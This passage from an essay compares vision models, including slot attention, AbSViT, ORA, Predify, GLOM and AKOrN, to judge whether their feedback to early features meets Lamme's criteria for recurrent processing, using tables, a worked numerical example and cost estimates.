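| Self-modulating model, MOVi-C | 58.9 | 46.8 |

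The extra rounds don't account for the improvement. In shorter training runs on COCO, DINOSAUR scored 34.8 on the first measure with three rounds and 28.5 with six, while the self-modulating model scored 37.3. Removing any one of four components, such as the codebook or the location multipliers, lowered the self-modulating model's score to between 35.1 and 36.3.

The size of the codebook mattered more. The model scored 37.3 with 512 entries, but 32.6 with 256 and 31.4 with 1,024, both worse than DINOSAUR without feedback. The researchers suggest that a small codebook can't represent enough categories, while a large one picks up irrelevant details. Returning poor information to an earlier step can therefore make grouping worse.

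More recent slot models haven't clearly gone further. Tian and colleagues add a layer that slightly adjusts the encoder's features, then combine the adjusted features with coarse slots. They present the layer as an alternative to fine-tuning the whole encoder, which suggests that the adjustment is learned in training and doesn't respond to the slots for each image. Chatzisavvas and colleagues still compute their keys and values from an unchanging set of input features.

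### Feedback into the encoder's layers

Other vision models do send signals back into the encoder. *Cognitive Steering in Deep Neural Networks via Long-Range Modulatory Feedback Connections* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2023) adds feedback pathways to AlexNet. The simplest version has two pathways, one from the output to the fourth convolutional layer and one from the fourth layer to the first, loosely modelled on the connections from inferotemporal cortex to V4 and from V4 to V1. The most elaborate version has five.

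The network processes the image once in the ordinary way, then processes the same image again with feedback from the first pass. If $L(x)$ is a layer's ordinary response and $F_p$ is the feedback computed from pass $p$, the layer's response on the next pass is

$$y_{p+1} = L(x_{p+1})\,(1 + F_p)$$

The model passes both tests by construction. First-layer responses can change on the second pass even though the image stays the same, and setting $F_p$ to zero everywhere restores the first-pass responses.

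The second pass classified photographs more accurately than the first, and accuracy levelled off after the third. The correlation between the model's responses and recordings from V1 rose from 0.492 on the first pass to 0.531 on the second, but the correlation with recordings from V2 fell slightly, from 0.341 to 0.333.

Only some of the pathways could produce figure-ground modulation. Signals from the output layer carry no information about location, so the network applies them equally across the whole image. They could strengthen all the vertical edges in the photograph, but they couldn't strengthen the book's edges without also strengthening the wallpaper's. Pathways between convolutional layers keep the layout of the image, so they could strengthen the book's edges alone. Konkle and Alvarez did not analyse whether they do.

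They also tested a form of top-down attention by replacing the network's own feedback with a signal for a category they wanted it to find. When two photographs were side by side, this raised the model's accuracy at naming a given photograph from 24.5% to 68.9%. When the photographs lay on top of each other, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 51.8%.

These results may be better evidence about attention than about Lamme's third stage. Wyatte and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feedback. Signals from within the visual areas reach V1 about 100 milliseconds after an image appears, even under anaesthesia. Attention signals from frontal and parietal areas arrive after at least 150 milliseconds, and usually after more than 200. Lamme says the third stage doesn't depend on attention, so the first kind is the relevant one. The network's default feedback, which comes from its own response to the image,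 matches that kind more closely than a target chosen by an experimenter does.

### Does it matter how the signal combines with the features?

AbSViT, a vision transformer by Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023), in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis*, adds its feedback instead of multiplying by it. It processes the image in four steps:

1. The encoder runs once in the ordinary way.
2. The model scales each output vector by its similarity to a "prior", a vector that represents what to look for. The prior can come from a question about the image. For ordinary classification, it is a learned vector that is the same for every image.
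3. Simple decoders send the scaled vectors back to the encoder's layers.
4. The encoder runs again, adding the returned signal to the value vectors in each attention layer.

The returned signal changes the outputs of the early layers, so AbSViT passes both tests.

A comparison on ImageNet with a very small transformer helps separate the effect of choosing an object from the effect of feeding that choice back.

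| Version | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 72.5% |
| Scales its output but sends nothing back | 72.8% |
| Sends its output back without scaling it | 73.4% |
| Multiplies the values in its layers by a mask | 72.5% |
| AbSViT | 74.1% |

Most of the gain required a return path, but the gain was small, and even smaller in a larger transformer (80.8% to 81.0%). Semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel with a category, improved by 1.2 to 2.0 points on three sets of photographs. This is only partial evidence of grouping, because semantic segmentation gives two people standing together the same label.

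Shi and colleagues got a more suggestive result when they decoded images from the input to the network's first layer. They could recover the whole picture from the feedforward signal alone and nothing recognisable from the returned signal alone, but in their examples the two signals together gave only the foreground object. This resembles figure-ground separation at an early stage, although a few example images are much weaker evidence than recordings that compare responses to the same lines in figure and background.

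Adding feedback worked better than multiplying by a mask here, but Konkle and Alvarez found that it caused more false detections. When they steered their network towards a category missing from the image, the version trained with additive feedback detected that category more often than the multiplicative version did. Multiplicative feedback protects against this kind of hallucination because it can't create a response where there was none.

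Illusory contours are also harder to explain if feedback can only multiply responses. V1 neurons respond to an illusory edge from about 100 milliseconds, shortly after they would respond to a real one. Wyatte and colleagues propose that feedback can drive neurons for features that are missing from the image. If only a bicycle's wheels are visible, for example, higher areas might activate lower neurons that respond to its frame. Multiplication alone couldn't activate an early unit that isn't already responding. Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues use multiplicative feedback in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, where it changes a unit's gain but not the threshold at which the unit becomes active.

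The evidence from monkeys mostly favours multiplicative feedback, but some V1 neurons in mice respond to a stimulus surrounding an empty patch, which additive feedback would allow. Either kind of feedback satisfies the anatomical reading, since both change the early response.

### A slot model with feedback to early features

The ORA model in Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky (2024), *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition*, comes close to combining capsules with the missing return path. A convolutional network sends its features to a set of slots, each of which represents one category with a vector, as in a capsule network. A decoder then reconstructs the object represented by the most active slot.

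Capsule networks and slot models usually stop once they have produced a reconstruction, but ORA turns the reconstruction into a mask and uses it to suppress early features outside the object's expected shape. It then processes the image again, for up to five passes, stopping earlier if its confidence in the answer is high enough. In one example, ORA first classified a noisy 3 as a 5, then corrected its answer after suppressing features that didn't fit its reconstruction.

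ORA also adjusts the connections between its later feature layer and the slots, weakening those that lead to a poor reconstruction. This gives it both mechanisms from the handle detector example. The mask changes early responses, while the adjusted connections change only how much of a response reaches each slot. When Ahn and colleagues removed each mechanism in turn, they found that the mask mattered more for accuracy and the connection changes mattered more for speed, measured by how many passes the model needed. This is good evidence that the distinction between responses and connections matters in practice.

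ORA's behaviour also resembled people's. It needed more feedback on the corrupted digits that took people longest to recognise, and it tended to confuse the same digits as people did. But the task was to recognise a single digit through noise or occlusion, and a single digit is easier to organise than a scene with a cup, a book and a table.

A newer model has stronger evidence of cortical effects. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with one pathway that extracts features and another that produces attention maps. The attention maps from one round multiply the feature maps in the next, at several levels of the network. In the first round the attention maps are flat, so they carry no information about the image or the task. The researchers call the resulting features "pre-attentive", and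 these features are a close counterpart of Lamme's feedforward sweep.

The model learned several kinds of grouping and search. In one task, a stationary digit lay between a moving background pattern and a moving foreground pattern that partly hid it. The model identified the digit 99% of the time and marked out its shape with a pixel error of 0.009, although for this task the researchers had trained it only to identify the digit. It had learned to mark out shapes from other tasks, so this wasn't unsupervised grouping of the kind slot attention performs.

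Training on recognition and segmentation also led some units to develop border-ownership coding, in which the response to an edge depends on which side of it the object lies. For the edge between the cup and the book, such a unit would signal that the edge belongs to the cup. Neurons in early visual cortex do this too. Border-ownership coding is closer to what RPT describes than higher accuracy would be, because it connects early responses to the organisation of objects.

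### Feedback that predicts the layer below

In predictive coding, a later layer sends the layer below a prediction of its activity, and the network adjusts its activity to reduce the prediction error while the image is still present. DINOSAUR uses its prediction error only for training.

Predify (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) adds this kind of feedback to existing feedforward networks. At each step, a layer's new activity combines the input from below, the prediction from above, its own previous activity and a correction that reduces its error in predicting the layer below. The model passes both tests, because the predictions from above can change early activity and we can remove them after training.

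In *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours in a recurrent neural network* (2021), Pang, O'May and colleagues used similar feedback to test one of the missing parts of perceptual organisation. They trained a network first to reconstruct natural images, then to distinguish real squares from randomly turned discs with gaps in them. They then showed it discs whose gaps suggested a square. The network with feedback classified these as squares more often than feedforward networks did, and the brightness of its reconstructions also showed the effect.

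This is better evidence than the classification alone, since a network could output "square" without any filling-in. It still doesn't show that feedback is the only way to produce the illusion. AlexNet seemed unable to show uncrowding until further training changed the result.

Feedback and horizontal connections can also work together. In *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the response $R_t$ of a layer is

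$$R_t = FF_t + C_{t-1}$$

where $FF_t$ is the input from below and $C_{t-1}$ is a contextual signal that can be positive or negative. The network computes this signal from feedback and horizontal interactions combined, and sets it to zero on the first pass. Silencing the whole signal would therefore not tell us which of the two caused a change. We would have to cut only the feedback.

### Letting all the levels settle together

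GLOM, Hinton's proposed successor to capsules, removes the separation between the encoder and the object vectors. Every image location has its own stack of vectors, for example one for a small part, one for the object and one for the scene. At each step, the model updates each vector by combining predictions from the levels below and above, the vector's previous value and the vectors at the same level in other locations. Locations that belong to the cup should gradually converge on the same object vector.

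GLOM would pass both tests, because the object level influences the part level while the image stays the same. It also has horizontal interactions between features, which slot attention lacks. But Hinton presented it as an idea, not a working system, so we can't tell from its design how well it would group features in a photograph.

*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), by Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, describes a network called AKOrN in which each unit is a small vector that rotates over time. Connected units pull each other into alignment, so features of the same object can come to point in similar directions. The units interact for several steps within one layer before the result passes to the next.

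AKOrN passes the first test, since activity in a layer changes while its input stays constant. It fails the second because later layers send nothing back to earlier ones, so there is no feedback connection to silence. It therefore doesn't qualify on the anatomical reading. But if we take Lamme's phrase "horizontal connections or feedback" literally, AKOrN is a better candidate than slot attention, because its early features influence one another directly.

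The table applies both tests and all three readings to these designs.

| Design | Early activity changes | Change depends on the return path | Anatomical | Algorithmic | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention with more rounds or slots | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Kim and colleagues | No, only slot-specific copies | Yes, but the change is only in the copies and the slots | No | Yes | Partly, with better scores |
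| Konkle and Alvarez | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grouping not tested |
| AbSViT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| ORA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, for single objects |
| Salehi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, across several tasks |
| Predify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, if we count illusory contours |
| GLOM | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | Yes, if built | Yes, if built | Unknown |
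| AKOrN | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |

### Closing the loop in the cup and book example

We can give the earlier numerical example a return path with one extra step. After the second round, the first slot's attention to the three features was 0.852, 0.741 and 0.148. Suppose the model now multiplies each feature by

$$1 + 0.4\,(a - 0.5)$$

where $a$ is the first slot's attention to it. A feature that belongs equally to both slots doesn't change. One that belongs mostly to the first slot becomes stronger, and one that belongs mostly to the second becomes weaker. For the first feature, the multiplier is

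$$1 + 0.4\,(0.852 - 0.5) = 1.141$$

The next table compares the third round with and without this feedback.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First feature (cup) | (1, 0) | (1.141, 0) |
| Second feature (cup) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.877, 0.219) |
| Third feature (book) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.859) |
| First slot's attention in round 3 | 0.939, 0.838, 0.061 | 0.958, 0.858, 0.087 |
| First slot after round 3 | (0.876, 0.124) | (0.970, 0.138) |
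| Second slot after round 3 | (0.164, 0.836) | (0.157, 0.744) |

This is a small version of figure-ground modulation. The cup's features start at their original strength and become stronger only after the model has assigned them mostly to the cup's slot. If the feedback came from the book's slot instead, the first feature's multiplier would be 0.859, so the same feature is about a third stronger as figure than as background. Replacing 0.4 with zero removes this difference and leaves the first two rounds unchanged.

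Even in this simple example, the feedback strengthens figure-ground modulation without improving every assignment. The first slot gets a larger share of both cup features, as it should, but its share of the book feature also rises, from 0.061 to 0.087. The feedback weakened the book feature, which shrank its scores for the two slots and brought them closer together.

The example also hides a decision. We chose the first slot as the figure, but slot attention treats all its slots alike. If both slots sent back the same kind of signal and we added the two adjustments together, they would cancel, because each feature's attention weights add up to one. For the first feature, the sum is

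$$0.4\,(0.852 - 0.5) + 0.4\,(0.148 - 0.5) = 0$$

A slot model would therefore need either a way to select a figure or feedback that carries more than each slot's share of attention. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each slot its own copy of the values, so their model has no single early response that changes.

### What would the return path cost?

Most of the added computation would come from running the encoder again. In DINOSAUR, the encoder accounts for about 71% of the computation and slot attention for less than 1%. Kim and colleagues could therefore repeat slot attention and increase the total by under 1%, from 47.32 to 47.62 billion operations per image. Running the encoder a second time would add about 71%, and running it after each of the first two rounds of slot attention would add about 143%. These figures exclude the feedback pathways themselves.

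For a standard-sized transformer, AbSViT's second pass and decoders raise the computation from 17.2 to 38.9 billion operations, while accuracy on ImageNet rises by 0.2 percentage points. The extra computation is hard to justify for classifying clear photographs, but it might be worthwhile for images with noise or occlusion, where ORA's feedback helped.

Feeding signals back only to the final feature map, as in the cup and book example, would take much less computation because the encoder would not have to run again. But it would affect only the encoder's last layer. The features most like those in V1 would stay the same, although Lamme no longer insists that feedback reach V1.

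Stability is another problem. In our example, if the model applies the multiplier to the original features each round, a feature always stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its original strength. If the model instead applied it to the features from the previous round, a feature that belonged entirely to the first slot would grow by 20% each time and be about six times as strong after ten rounds. This could amplify an early mistake. Konkle and Alvarez limited the range of their multipliers and found that stronger steering improved accuracy up to a point, then reduced it.

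A feedback model also needs training that makes its feedback useful. Shi and colleagues found that AbSViT learned only weak top-down attention from ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show one object. For images with several objects, they had to multiply the feedback signal by ten. They also found that forcing each layer to predict the one below made the features worse for classification, so they used the prediction error to train only the feedback decoders.

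Adding feedback to slot attention raises a further problem. Because the model learns without labels, the slots could fit the features better just by simplifying the features. One precaution would be to compare the final reconstruction with the original image instead of the modified features. Another would be to start each round from the encoder's original output, so that the slots can't gradually erase whatever doesn't fit.

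### Is the anatomical reading too easy to satisfy?

One line of arithmetic gave the example a return path, and the same line would work in slot attention. Even if we reduced 0.4 to 0.0001, the features would still depend on the slots, and silencing the feedback would still remove the change, so the model would pass both tests with an effect too small to matter. It seems wrong that such a small effect could separate a system with recurrent processing from one without it.

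This is a good argument against treating feedback as *sufficient* for what Lamme describes. The algorithmic reading has the same weakness, since a program for finding square roots satisfies it. Doerig and colleagues' control network is an example from a real model, since it had feedback but did not show uncrowding.

The ease of adding feedback is a weaker argument against treating it as *necessary*. A necessary condition can be easy to meet, and slot attention still doesn't meet this one. Lamme already accepts that some recurrent loops are not conscious and that the theory needs further conditions. Specifying those conditions is more urgent if feedback is easy to add, but that ease doesn't show that a one-way model has the interactions he describes.

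The most natural extra condition is that the feedback must help organise the scene. As a third test, we could silence the return path in the trained network and check whether the grouping gets worse. This would exclude the version with 0.0001, because its grouping would hardly change. It would also combine the anatomical and functional readings, which together fit Lamme's description of the third stage better than either does alone.

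ORA comes close to passing the third test, since removing its mask reduced accuracy more than removing its connection changes, but its task was to recognise single objects. Kim and colleagues' top-down pathway helps divide photographs into several objects, but it doesn't reach the encoder's features. A more convincing experiment would send signals from competing slots back into the encoder and train the whole model on photographs. Researchers could then switch off the return path in the trained model and measure how well it separates the objects and whether its early units still respond differently to the same edge in figure and background. If only the early units' responses changed, the model would have feedback to early features but would not need it to group the book's edges.
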